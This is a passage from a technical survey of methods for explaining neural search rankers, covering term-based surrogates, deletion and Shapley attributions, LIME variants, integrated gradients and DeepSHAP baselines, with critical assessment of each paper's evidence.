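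There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten words from 1,000, but only 3.6 million ways to order ten documents. Huge numbers of word sets must therefore produce the same order. This is why the wrong words can match a ranker's order so closely, and why a search for high fidelity won't necessarily find the words that the ranker uses.

Document pairs from further down the list rule out many of the wrong sets of words. Words such as "clear" and "different" probably occur at every depth, so a combination of them can put the top ten documents in the right order by chance but can't separate them from the hundreds below. The right words can separate them because RM3-10 used those words to rank the ten documents at the top.

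Overfitting doesn't explain all of the results. Another test ranker, EMB, uses words whose vectors lie close to the query's in a standard set of word vectors. The method found 75% of EMB's words with the top ten plus mixed pairs, but practically none (0.1%) with the top ten alone. In the second case it also failed to copy the list, with a local fidelity of only 0.31. Singh and Anand nevertheless describe the trend as the same for both rankers.

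With access to scores, the share of right words for RM3-10 rose to 87%. This equals the share of the right words that were among the 1,000 candidates, because the filter removed every wrong one. RM3-10's score depends only on the words in its expanded query, so deleting any other word leaves the score unchanged and the filter can hardly fail. In a neural ranker, almost any edit may change the score a little, which makes wrong words much harder to filter out.

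A set with 87% of the words right had a local fidelity of only 0.58, while the set with 13% right reached 0.96. High fidelity on the top results is therefore very weak evidence that the ranker uses those words. It is better to measure fidelity on pairs that were not used to choose the words, check whether the same words are chosen when the sampled pairs change, and test each word's effect on the neural ranker itself.

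### The DRMM and DESM case

Singh and Anand also applied the method to DRMM and DESM, two early neural rankers. DRMM compares the vectors of query words and document words, counts how many similarities fall into each range, and feeds the counts to a small network. DESM combines ordinary word matching with the similarity between a query vector and a document vector. The table shows some of the words the method found for each ranker.

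| Query | DRMM | DESM |
|---|---|---|
| afghanistan flag | US, official, inscription, time, transit, dave, november | symbol, nation, flagpole, hoist, general, banner, flagstaff |
| fidel castro | havana, domestic, cuba, invest, intestine, real, medical | cuban, havana, dictator, communist, president, raul, gonzalez |
| how to find the mean | x, statistics, plus, know | actually, say, want, meant |

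For "mean", DESM's explanation terms seem to relate to what people mean, and DRMM's to statistics. Singh and Anand propose that differences in training data explain the results for the other two queries. DESM's word vectors came from Wikipedia, and its terms are fairly general. DRMM was trained on Robust04, which Singh and Anand describe as a news collection from 2004. They connect "US" with the war in Afghanistan and the medical terms with Castro's illness.

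The dates don't fit this explanation. Robust04 is named after the year of its evaluation, but its articles appeared roughly between 1989 and 1996, before the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 and Castro's intestinal surgery in 2006. The explanation terms came from ClueWeb09 pages crawled in 2009. They can refer to later events because those pages do, regardless of what the ranker learned in training.

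Even without this problem, the case would be anecdotal, because it covers only six queries and gives no fidelity figures for any of them. DRMM and DESM also differ in architecture, so a difference in their explanation terms may not come from the training data. A proper test would be to train the same architecture on two news collections from different periods, then count over many queries how often each trained model ranks pages about period-specific events higher.

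The words may also be poor descriptions of the two rankings. For DESM, Singh and Anand treated the words closest to the query's vector as the right answers. With scores available, the method found 55% of them according to one table and 72% according to another, apparently with the same settings. Local fidelity was 0.19 in both tables, so only about 60% of the top-ten pairs were in the right order. For DRMM, Lyu and Anand later ran the greedy method on a separately trained copy, and it kept 57% of the pairs on ClueWeb09, which is barely better than chance.

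### MULTIPLEX: three simple rankers at once

One reason for low fidelity may be that a neural ranker uses more than word counts. Lyu and Anand's method, MULTIPLEX, tries to capture this by combining three simple rankers:

- Term matching counts how often the query words occur, divided by the document's length.
- The position-aware ranker does the same but divides each count by the paragraph's number, so an occurrence in the third paragraph counts a third as much as one in the first.
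- Semantic similarity averages the cosine similarity between every query word and every document word, using GloVe, a standard set of vectors with one fixed vector per word.

Each simple ranker j has its own preference matrix M_j, with the same candidate words and the same pairs. MULTIPLEX chooses one set of words for all three by solving

$$\min_x\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tanh(v_i) + \lVert x \rVert, \qquad v = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \tanh(x^\top M_j)$$

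The vector x holds a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate word, and v_i is the combined support for preference pair i. Coverage jumps whenever a sum crosses zero, which standard optimisers can't handle, so the outer tanh replaces the jump with a smooth curve from −1 to 1. The inner tanh puts the three rankers on a common scale. Otherwise the position-aware ranker, whose scores cover a much wider range, could outweigh the others. The term ‖x‖ penalises large selections, and a constraint also limits the total of x.

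Lyu and Anand tested the method on a BERT cross-encoder, on DPR (a dense retriever) and on DRMM, with 40 queries each from ClueWeb09 and the 2019 Deep Learning Track. They used 200 candidate words, 500 sampled pairs and at most ten explanation terms. Fidelity here is the share of pairs kept among the top hundred documents, not τ. Each cell gives the ClueWeb09 result first.

| Neural ranker | Query words alone, three simple rankers | Greedy method, one simple ranker | MULTIPLEX |
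|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| DPR | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| DRMM | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.85 |

The paper reports a fidelity gain of 37 to 54% over existing methods. However, the scoring rule favours MULTIPLEX, because a pair counts as explained if any one of its three simple rankers orders it correctly, while the greedy method has only one ranker. Three independent rankers that ordered documents at random would explain 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5% of pairs under this rule, which is about what MULTIPLEX achieves. The real chance level is lower because the two word-counting rankers often agree, and it would be 75% if they always did. The chance level for the greedy method is 50%.

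The comparison with query words alone is fairer because it uses the same three rankers and the same rule. In that comparison, the explanation terms add only 5 to 7 percentage points. Lyu and Anand also ran their optimisation with term matching alone and report that it beat the greedy method, so some of the improvement comes from a better search.

Combining simple rankers doesn't always improve fidelity for a single query. Lyu's thesis lists the explanation terms for the query "adobe indian houses" and measures fidelity only on document pairs whose scores differ clearly. Term matching chose words such as "pdf", "style" and "house" and reached a fidelity of 0.85. Semantic similarity chose "pueblo", "amarillo", "castroville", "outhouse", "abourezk" and "alcove" and reached 0.95. MULTIPLEX, which combines rankers, chose the first five of those words plus "pdf" and reached 0.91.

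The word "pdf" suggests the software company Adobe, while "pueblo" suggests houses made of mud brick. Both sets of terms fit the ranking fairly well, so we can't use them to tell which sense of "adobe" the neural ranker favours. Terms chosen by semantic similarity need particular care because they can raise the score of a document that doesn't contain them. For example, high-ranking pages may not mention alcoves even if "alcove" is in the set.

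Lyu and Anand suggest that MULTIPLEX can reveal several topics behind an ambiguous query. For "bobcat", its terms include "felidae" (the cat family), "gvwr" (a vehicle weight rating) and "north". Lyu and Anand assigned the terms by hand to four topics: the animal, hunting it, a machinery maker and the Charlotte Bobcats basketball team. The paper reports no check of whether other people would assign them the same way, which matters because someone who knows which topics to expect can easily find one for almost any word.

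They tested the terms' effect on the neural rankers by adding each method's explanation terms to a low-ranked document and running the ranker again. MULTIPLEX's terms raised the document furthest on average. This is better evidence of a content preference than fidelity is, because the test changes the document. But all the terms were added together, so the test can't show which of them mattered. Adding ten words related to the query also makes a document look more relevant in general.

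"Wikipedia" was an explanation term for many different queries. Lyu and Anand find this unsurprising because annotators usually marked Wikipedia pages as relevant. The rankers may have learned to give higher scores to pages containing the word itself, which would be a spurious preference, or to pages with the style or content of an encyclopedia. Adding and deleting only the word would help to distinguish these possibilities.

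### Equivalent queries for BM25

The surrogates so far only reorder documents that an earlier search step has supplied. *Explain like I am BM25* (Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues, 2023) takes on the harder task of finding an equivalent query, with which BM25 would retrieve the neural ranker's top ten from the whole collection. A vague word that happens to sort ten passages correctly is less useful here, because it would also retrieve other passages.

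The search starts from an empty query. Each step adds a word from the neural ranker's top ten passages or removes one already in the query, and BM25 runs the new query. The program always continues from the best query it hasn't yet explored, so it can return to an earlier query if a promising one doesn't lead to better ones. It treats the original query words like any others, so the final query may not include them.

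Llordes and colleagues measured fidelity by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares how many documents two lists share at each depth and gives more weight to the top. They tested five neural systems on the 2019 Deep Learning queries. Replacing the original query with the equivalent query raised BM25's RBO with the neural lists from 0.10–0.12 to 0.49–0.52, and the number of passages shared between the two lists rose from about three in ten to roughly seven.

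A simpler greedy search with the same goal reached a fidelity of only 0.22. A short query that explains a ranking may therefore exist even when fidelity is low, because the search can miss it.

An equivalent query can also retrieve the same passages as the complex ranker but order them differently. For a query about what durable medical equipment consists of, the equivalent query was "medic consist equip item patient" (the program cuts words down to their stems). With this query, BM25 returned the same ten passages as MonoT5, a neural ranker built on a language model, and Llordes and colleagues call this an effective explanation. But the RBO was only 0.21, so the order was very different, and the query can't explain why MonoT5 placed one of these passages above another.

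Their main example compares two systems on the query "what is the most popular food in switzerland". The equivalent query for MonoT5 contained "vacherin", and the one for a version of ColBERT contained "appenzel", from Appenzeller, which are both Swiss cheeses. Llordes and colleagues take this as a sign that the two systems use different concepts. Each cheese may instead appear in a passage that only one of the systems ranked in its top ten, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Swapping the two words and measuring how much fidelity falls would show whether the surrogate depends on the particular cheese. Testing whether the neural rankers depend on it would require editing the passages.

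The equivalent queries also improved BM25's search results. Its NDCG for the top ten rose from 0.46 to between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.65 to 0.73 for the neural systems. This doesn't show that the neural systems rely on the same words, because the words in the equivalent queries came from passages that those systems had picked out. Any query that retrieves those passages again will produce much of the same improvement.

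### Weighted words

The methods above either include a word or leave it out, and an included word can only raise a document's score, so they can't represent a word that the ranker counts against a document. In *Towards Explaining Query Expansion Performance in Information Retrieval*, Saha, Dutta and colleagues (2026) use a more flexible query with a weight for each word. They aim to explain why query expansion methods succeed or fail, but part of their mathematics could also help explain neural rankers.

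They construct an ideal expanded query, one with which BM25 would place the relevant documents at the top. In one version, they find the weights Q by solving

$$\min_Q\; \lVert XQ - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert Q \rVert^2$$

Each row of X holds the BM25 weights of the words in one document, so XQ gives every document's score. Y is a positive constant for relevant documents and zero for the others, and the term with λ discourages large weights. Saha and colleagues found that expanded queries closer to the ideal one tended to retrieve better results across several TREC collections.

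If Y held a neural ranker's scores instead of relevance labels, the ideal query would become a surrogate for that ranker, with negative weights for words that go with low scores. The paper doesn't try this, and the scores wouldn't determine a unique set of words. A collection's vocabulary is usually much larger than a list of scored documents, so many sets of weights would fit equally well, and the λ term would select the one with the smallest weights.

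Requiring the same word associations to work for many queries at once rules out more of these alternatives. *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* (2024) imposes this requirement, and adding its word associations to BM25 raised the average correlation with a cross-encoder's scores from 0.507 to 0.630 across several test collections.

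## Removing words and measuring the change in score

An explanation term can fit a ranking well without having any effect on the neural ranker. Deleting a word from a document and running the ranker again tests the effect directly. The deletion score of a word w is

$$\Delta_w = f(q,d) - f(q,\,d\setminus w)$$

where d∖w is the document without w. A positive value means that the word was raising the document's score. The result holds for one document under one query, and the method can only test words that the document already contains.

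Qiao, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, removed one random word from each candidate passage for 100 MS MARCO queries and compared a BERT cross-encoder's scores before and after. They never removed stopwords (very common words such as "the"). BERT gave most passages a probability of relevance close to 0 or 1. Most deletions barely changed this score, but a few lowered it from about 1 to nearly 0. Deletions often changed the scores of Conv-KNRM, an older neural ranker that matches short phrases by the similarity of their vectors, but less dramatically.

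Many of the words that mattered most to BERT came from the query or closely paraphrased it. For the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink", the most important words were "macchiato" and "coffee" for BERT, while Conv-KNRM depended on "visible mark", which refers to the milk in the drink. For "What is a PMI id", the most important words were "PMI" for BERT and "schedule a meeting" for Conv-KNRM. Qiao, Xiong and colleagues found this by reading examples and gave no counts, so we can't tell how often a word from outside the query was decisive.

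In one experiment, removing all the stopwords left the quality of BERT's rankings unchanged. Yet BERT's attention weights, which control how much each word's internal representation draws on the other words, were as large for stopwords as for other words. A large attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a word affects the score.

Probabilities near 1 can hide real effects. A cross-encoder computes an unbounded score, then maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. If a deletion lowers the unbounded score from 8 to 5, the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.993. On a plot this looks like no change, but among candidates that all score above 0.99 it could lower the document's rank by many places. The finding that most words don't matter may partly result from measuring changes in probability.

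Rare words tend to matter more than common ones. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* describes an experiment by Formal and colleagues in which hiding rare words changed ColBERT's ranking more than hiding common ones, though a word's importance didn't always match its rarity.

### When either of two words is enough

Deletion scores fail when a document contains two words that do the same job. Suppose that a scorer looks for "carpet" and "rug" and is satisfied with either:

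$$s = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Here, x₁ is 1 if the document contains "carpet" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for "rug". A document with both words scores 1. Deleting either word alone leaves the score at 1, so both deletion scores are 0. But deleting both words lowers the score to 0, so together they account for the entire score.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total among players who produced it together. *llmSHAP* (2025) gives the formula for player i in a set X of players as

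$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In our case the players are words, and v(S) is the score of the document when only the words in S remain. The formula is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in score when word i arrives. With two words there are two orders. "Carpet" raises the score from 0 to 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second:

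$$\phi_{\text{carpet}} = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$$

The same calculation gives "rug" 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the score of the full document and that of an empty one. Shapley values always add up to this difference, a property called efficiency. They also give equal credit to words that contribute equally to every set (symmetry) and no credit to a word that never changes the score.

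A Shapley value of 0.5 is still ambiguous. If the scorer required both words, with s = x₁x₂, each would again get 0.5, because the score would rise from 0 to 1 when the second word was added. But deleting either word would then lower the score from 1 to 0, so both deletion scores would be 1. Reporting both measures helps because a word with a high Shapley value and a deletion score near 0 probably has a substitute elsewhere in the text. Each word's Shapley value also shrinks as the number of substitutes grows. With ten interchangeable words, each gets only 0.1, so a strong preference for a topic may look like ten weak preferences for words.

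An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of a passage's words. A passage of 60 different words has about 10¹⁸ subsets, so researchers score only a sample of them.

### LIME and the cut-off in EXS

LIME also works from a sample of shortened documents. It deletes words at random, records the model's output for each version, and fits a linear model to the results. In its usual form, it solves

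$$\min_{b,w}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - b - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Each z is one version of the document, with zᵢ equal to 1 if word i is still there. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, and the fitted coefficient wᵢ is the attribution for word i.

The scores LIME gives to words depend on the choice of π. If the four possible versions in the carpet example have equal weight, each word gets 0.5. If the full text instead has weight 1, each text with one word has weight 0.5, and the empty text has weight 0.1, each word gets 0.2, because the fit then depends mostly on versions that score 1. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, does the same kind of fit with weights chosen so that the exact solution is the Shapley value.

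LIME's designers intended it for classifiers, which output the probability of a category. Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, adapted it to rankers by converting each score into a probability that the document is relevant. A user of the system chooses between three conversions:

- Top-k binary: the probability is 1 if the shortened document scores higher than the document at rank k, and 0 otherwise.
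- Score-based: the probability is the shortened document's score divided by the score of the top document, with a maximum of 1. This only makes sense if scores are positive, which the unbounded scores of a cross-encoder need not be.
- Rank-based: the probability is 1 − rank/k within the top k, and 0 below it.

The answer can depend entirely on this choice. In the earlier list for "can you do yoga from a chair", the top five scores were 9.37, 9.34, 9.31, 9.31 and 9.29. If deleting a word lowered the first document's score to 9.30, the document would fall to fourth place.

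| Conversion | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k binary, k = 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-k binary, k = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Score-based | 1 | 0.99 |
| Rank-based, k = 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The ranker's response is the same in every row, but the setting determines whether the word counts as having no effect, a decisive effect or something in between. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) report in *RankSHAP* that this happens in practice with EXS, whose attributions contradict one another across its settings.

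To explain why document A ranks above document B, EXS sets the cut-off at B's score, so the coefficients show which words keep A above B. To summarize which words the ranker associates with relevance, EXS adds up each word's coefficients over the top k documents.

Singh and Anand demonstrated the system with DRMM and the query "Rail Strikes" on Associated Press articles, using 2,000 shortened versions per explanation. For the top article, "unrest" and "walkouts" counted in favour of relevance and "jimmy" counted against it. "Railway" and "union" accounted for the difference between this article and another one. These words are plausible, but they come from a single query, and "jimmy" could be an accident of the random deletions. Running the explanation again with new deletions would show whether "jimmy" keeps its negative coefficient.

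### A Shapley value for a whole list

EXS explains a list by adding up explanations of single documents. This can mislead, because a word that raises every document's score equally doesn't affect their order. RankingSHAP and RankSHAP instead remove a word from all the documents at once and rank them again. Since v(S) must be a number in the Shapley formula, both methods have to convert the new order to a number.

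Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, use Kendall's τ between the original order π and the order π_S that the ranker returns when it sees only the features in S:

$$v(S) = \tau(\pi, \pi_S)$$

A feature gets a high value if the ranker needs it to reproduce the original order. Other measures can replace τ, such as one based only on the top ten or on one document's position.

Chowdhury and colleagues use a measure of the quality of the new order. It can be any measure of the form

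$$v(S) = \sum_{j} g(\mathrm{rel}_j)\, h(j)$$

where rel_j is the relevance of the document at rank j, g doesn't decrease with relevance, and h doesn't increase with rank. In their main experiments it is NDCG. The relevance values can come from human judges, but where these are missing, the ranker's own scores can replace them.

This invented example shows how much the choice matters. A ranker gives documents A, B and C the scores 3, 2 and 1. Removing "household" from all three changes the order to B, A, C. A human judge considers only B relevant.

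| Value function | All words | Without "household" | Contribution of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ with the original order | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| NDCG, ranker's scores as relevance | 1 | 0.92 | +0.08 |
| NDCG, human labels | 0.63 | 1 | −0.37 |

(The Shapley value would average such contributions over all subsets of the other words.) With human labels, the word gets a negative value because it leads the ranker to a worse order. This helps find spurious preferences, but a word that helps in some places and hurts in others can get a value near zero even if the ranker depends on it heavily. τ is better for finding out what the ranker uses.

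Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on an invented hiring model whose rules they knew. Candidates who missed the minimum requirements lost 90% of their score, unless they came from a favoured university. When all the candidates met the requirements, RankingSHAP correctly gave the requirements feature a value near zero, but ordinary Shapley values for individual candidates still showed it as important. When a list included a candidate from a university that the model penalised, only RankingSHAP gave the university feature more weight than it had in an ordinary list.

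This sensitivity to context can hide content preferences. If every candidate mentions carpets, the word "carpet" may get a value near zero, even though the ranker would strongly favour a page with the word over one without it. Only an attribution for individual documents, or a more varied set of candidates, would reveal this preference.

In their larger test, Heuss and colleagues used two public ranking datasets and a ranker made of decision trees. The ranker's inputs were 46 or 136 precomputed numbers, depending on the dataset, rather than words. On the smaller dataset, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features within 0.1 ranks of their reference position on average, compared with 1.2 for the best version of RankLIME, which fits LIME to whole lists. On the larger dataset, the figures were 0.7 and 13.2. But the reference was a more heavily sampled estimate of the same Shapley value,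 so the test shows that RankingSHAP accurately estimates importance as it defines it, not that this definition is right. Heuss and colleagues themselves advise caution here.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested word attributions for neural rankers on 250 queries from each of MS MARCO and Robust04. For each query, they kept the seven words with the strongest attributions and scored each document by adding up the values of those it contained. They measured fidelity as τ between the resulting order and the ranker's. The figures below are for MS MARCO.

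| Method | BERT, top 10 | BERT, top 100 | BM25, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

A τ of 0.59 means that seven words order about 80% of the pairs correctly, and 0.39 means about 70%. The BM25 column suggests that the test itself limits how high τ can go. BM25 does little more than add up contributions from query words, yet even RankSHAP reaches only 0.63 on it, probably because the reconstruction ignores how often a word occurs and how long the document is. This likely also explains some of the missing fidelity for BERT.

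The RankSHAP paper also describes a study in which 30 people saw sets of five passages with a bar chart of attributions, put the passages in order and guessed the query. The τ between their order and BERT's was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random values. The paper reports a lead of 19.1% over the strongest competitor, but this figure matches the lead over RankLIME (0.47). The lead over RankingSHAP is about 8%, which could easily be chance with roughly 60 passage sets per method. The two methods differed more on the guessed queries, whose similarity to the real query GPT-4 rated at 0.69 for RankSHAP and 0.58 for RankingSHAP.

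Chowdhury and colleagues also claim that RankingSHAP violates the axioms of the Shapley value, including efficiency and symmetry, whereas Heuss and colleagues claim that it inherits them. Heuss and colleagues seem to be right, because Shapley's theorem covers any function that assigns a number to each set of features, and τ with the original order is such a function. Chowdhury and colleagues instead describe RankingSHAP as minimising the squared τ between the ranker's order and a surrogate's. This isn't the procedure that Heuss and colleagues describe, and it would favour a surrogate whose order was unrelated to the ranker's. The axioms determine how to divide a number among the words, but they give no reason to divide NDCG rather than τ.

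### Which document words answer which query words

An attribution shows that a word matters but not which part of the query it serves. *Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance* (Kim, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) studies how to test claims about which part of the query a document word serves. Its example is the query "Where is SIGIR 2022" (a computing conference) and the document "SIGIR 2022 will be held in Madrid". To a human reader, "in Madrid" answers "Where is".

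Shortening the query to "Where is" failed as a test of whether the document needs "in Madrid" to count as relevant. The ranker, a BERT model trained on MS MARCO, treated the shortened query as a question about the expression "where is". The document was already irrelevant to that question, so removing words from it couldn't show whether it needed them.

Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the rest of the query instead of deleting it. The query becomes "Where is CIKM 2022", which names a different conference, and they add "CIKM 2022" to the document so that this part of the query has a match. If removing "in Madrid" now makes the document irrelevant, the phrase was probably answering "Where is". They only used replacements that didn't make a document relevant on their own.

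The comparison of the tests used 3,176 cases from 50 queries and two ways of aligning words. One paired each query word with the same word in the document, and the other picked the same number of document words at random. A good test should usually favour the exact matches. When the ranker's output was a yes-or-no decision, the deletion test distinguished the two alignments in only 13% of cases, and the replacement test did so in 68%, nearly always in favour of the exact match.

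Most of that advantage disappears if the ranker's scores are available. When the tests used the size of the change in score, the deletion test preferred the exact match in 85% of cases and the replacement test in 86%. The replacement test was still better at rejecting bad alignments, accepting 34% of the random ones compared with 87% for the deletion test. The experiment did not test whether the method can find an alignment such as "Where is" with "in Madrid", because the correct alignments were all identical words.

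### Texts with holes in them

All of these methods depend on how the ranker scores text with words missing. Rankers learn from ordinary passages, so they may never have seen text like "Blot the, pour cold on the carpet". If that passage gets a low score, the missing words may have been important, or the ranker may be reacting unpredictably to unfamiliar text.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that the edit caused the change in the model's score. But they argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random values training started from. Their extreme example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's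 importance, one replaces it with a blank and compares the outputs. Because the model was never trained on blanks, its output for the blank is largely arbitrary, which makes the attribution largely arbitrary too.

The problem gets worse as more words are removed. Most single deletions barely changed BERT's scores in the experiment by Qiao, Xiong and colleagues, so removing one word seems to do little damage. However, the Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so about half of its comparisons, by weight, involve texts missing more than half their words.

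Deleting query words can also change the question. RankSHAP removes each word from both the query and the documents. Without "rail", the query "rail strikes" becomes "strikes", for which an article about baseball might be a good result. The value for "rail" then combines the effect of removing it from the documents with the effect of changing the query. Researchers studying content preferences can leave the query intact, as Hase and colleagues did in their attribution experiments.

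Hase and colleagues compared five ways to make the damaged text less strange. They tested them on classifiers, built from BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, that judged the sentiment of film reviews or decided whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming that stranger inputs cause larger falls.

- Replacing the word with a neutral filler, the mask token, was one of the two best methods. BERT knows this token from its first phase of training, in which it predicts missing words.
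- Hiding the word by changing the attention mask, so that no other word can draw on it, worked about as well.
- Cutting the word out, as in the deletion score, was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method.
- Setting the word's vector to zero was up to 10.5 points worse.
- Replacing the word with likely alternatives from a language model, and averaging over them, was regularly more than 10 points worse.

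The poor result for natural replacements is surprising, since they produce the most normal text, but accuracy may be an unfair measure here. If a language model replaces "dull" with "great" in a film review, the correct label changes too, so classifying the new text correctly counts as an error. Similarly, a natural replacement may have its own effect on a ranker's score, so the change in score reflects both the removed word and the new one.

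Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on damaged texts. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged inputs and almost eliminated the differences between the methods of removal. It also made words appear less important. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words that a random search had found most important lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, but lowered the confidence of a model trained on damaged texts by only 32. Much of the 56-point drop may have occurred because the damaged input was unlike the ordinary model's training texts, though the model trained on damaged texts may also use words differently.

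Retraining can't show what an existing ranker prefers, because the explanation would then describe a different model. The training might also work poorly for ranking, which none of these experiments tested. A passage that has lost 95% of its words may no longer answer the query, so labelling it as relevant could teach the ranker to give high scores to fragments that don't answer it.

For an existing ranker, the practical options are to replace words with a neutral filler and to compare the resulting changes in score. For example, one can replace "household" with the mask token, then do the same to several unimportant words in the same passage to see how much of the change comes from damaging the text. If replacing "household" lowers the score no more than replacing the other words does, there is no evidence that the ranker prefers it. A larger drop does not show whether the ranker rewards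 the word or its meaning, but replacing "household" with "domestic" would help to separate the two.

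## Gradient attributions, and how attributions are tested

Removing words takes many runs of the ranker, and many of the shortened texts look nothing like its training data. An investigator who has the ranker's parameters can use gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the score changes as an input changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every word at once. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient method to find the most important neurons in three cross-encoders, partly because altering neurons one at a time is hard at that scale.

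### What a gradient measures

A neural ranker begins by turning each word into a vector of several hundred numbers, the word's embedding. The gradient of the score with respect to a word's embedding e contains the slope of the score along each of these numbers. If the embedding shifts by a small vector δ, then

$$f(e+\delta) - f(e) \approx \nabla_e f \cdot \delta$$

Researchers reduce the gradient to one number per word by taking its length or its dot product with the embedding. The dot product, or gradient × input, estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The estimate is right only if the score changes at a constant rate as the embedding shrinks.

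The gradient varies with the input in the scorer min(1, x₁ + x₂), which gives the full score of 1 to a document containing "carpet", "rug" or both. When both words are present, x₁ and x₂ are each 1 and their sum is 2. Lowering x₁ to 0.99 leaves the sum above 1, so the score doesn't change and the gradient with respect to x₁ is 0. The same is true of x₂. These gradients correctly describe the effect of a tiny change, but they don't measure what the words contributed, because a document with neither word would score 0.

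Real rankers have flat regions too. When a ranker's output probability is near 1, its gradient is small, just as the effects of deletions are. The gradient of a probability p is the gradient of the unbounded score multiplied by p(1 − p), which is only 0.0003 at p = 0.9997. Differentiating the unbounded score avoids this shrinkage.

A tiny change to a word's embedding doesn't correspond to any edit of the text, since the nearest other word's embedding is some distance away. Gradients can still help identify which words are worth trying, and programs that search for words that raise a ranker's score use them this way.

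### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, average the slope along a path instead of reading it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that ideally carries no information, to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

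In practice, a program averages the gradient over a number of steps along the line, as Saha and colleagues describe in their survey. For text, x_j is one number in a word's embedding, and the word's attribution is the sum of the results over the whole embedding.

In the carpet example, the baseline can be a document with neither word. Along the path both inputs equal α, so the score is min(1, 2α). The slope for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5, and each word gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is the difference between the document's score and the baseline's. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference.

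If the scorer requires both words, with s = x₁x₂, the slope for each word along the path is α, which again averages 0.5. Integrated gradients, like the Shapley value, therefore give the same attributions to interchangeable words as to words that only count together. The plain gradient distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

The match with the Shapley value is a coincidence of the example. The scorer min(1, 2x₁ + x₂) gives every text the same score as the original scorer, because a document with either word scores 1 and a document with neither scores 0. The Shapley values therefore stay at 0.5 each. But the score along the path levels off at α = 1/3, and the integrated gradients become 2/3 for "carpet" and 1/3 for "rug". Integrated gradients depend on how the network scores partly present words, which no document contains, so two rankers that agree on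 every text can receive different attributions.

The baseline matters just as much, because attributions explain why the document's score differs from the baseline's. If the baseline already contains "carpet", it also scores 1, so both words correctly get 0.

### Which document should count as blank?

A black image is a common baseline for image models. In *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019) looked for an equivalent baseline for document ranking. DeepSHAP runs the document and a reference document (the baseline) through the network, compares their activations, and passes the differences back from the score to the words. The resulting word attributions approximate Shapley values.

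The DeepSHAP study tested DRMM and two other early neural rankers, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM, which both apply image-recognition networks to a table of similarities between query words and document words. The top three documents for each of 50 difficult Robust04 queries were explained by comparison with five kinds of reference document, with the query kept the same. The explanations were then compared with LIME's by counting how many of LIME's ten most important words were among DeepSHAP's top 50.

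| Reference document | DRMM | MatchPyramid | PACRR-DRMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens outside the vocabulary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Words common in the whole collection | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Words unlikely in the query's top 1,000 documents | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Random document from outside the top 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Random document from the bottom of the top 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

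No reference was best for all three rankers. The explanations also differed a lot between references. In most cases, fewer than half of all the words in two references' lists appeared in both.

For example, changing the reference changed the explanation of DRMM's score for the query "cult lifestyles" and an article about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. When the reference consisted of unlikely words, the top ten words included "cult", "style", "elite", "saloon" and "september". When it was a document from the bottom of the ranking, they included "cult", "college", "university", "buccaneers" and "feudings". LIME's top ten shared six words with the first list but only "cult" with the second. A reader who saw only the second list might conclude that DRMM favours articles about universities.

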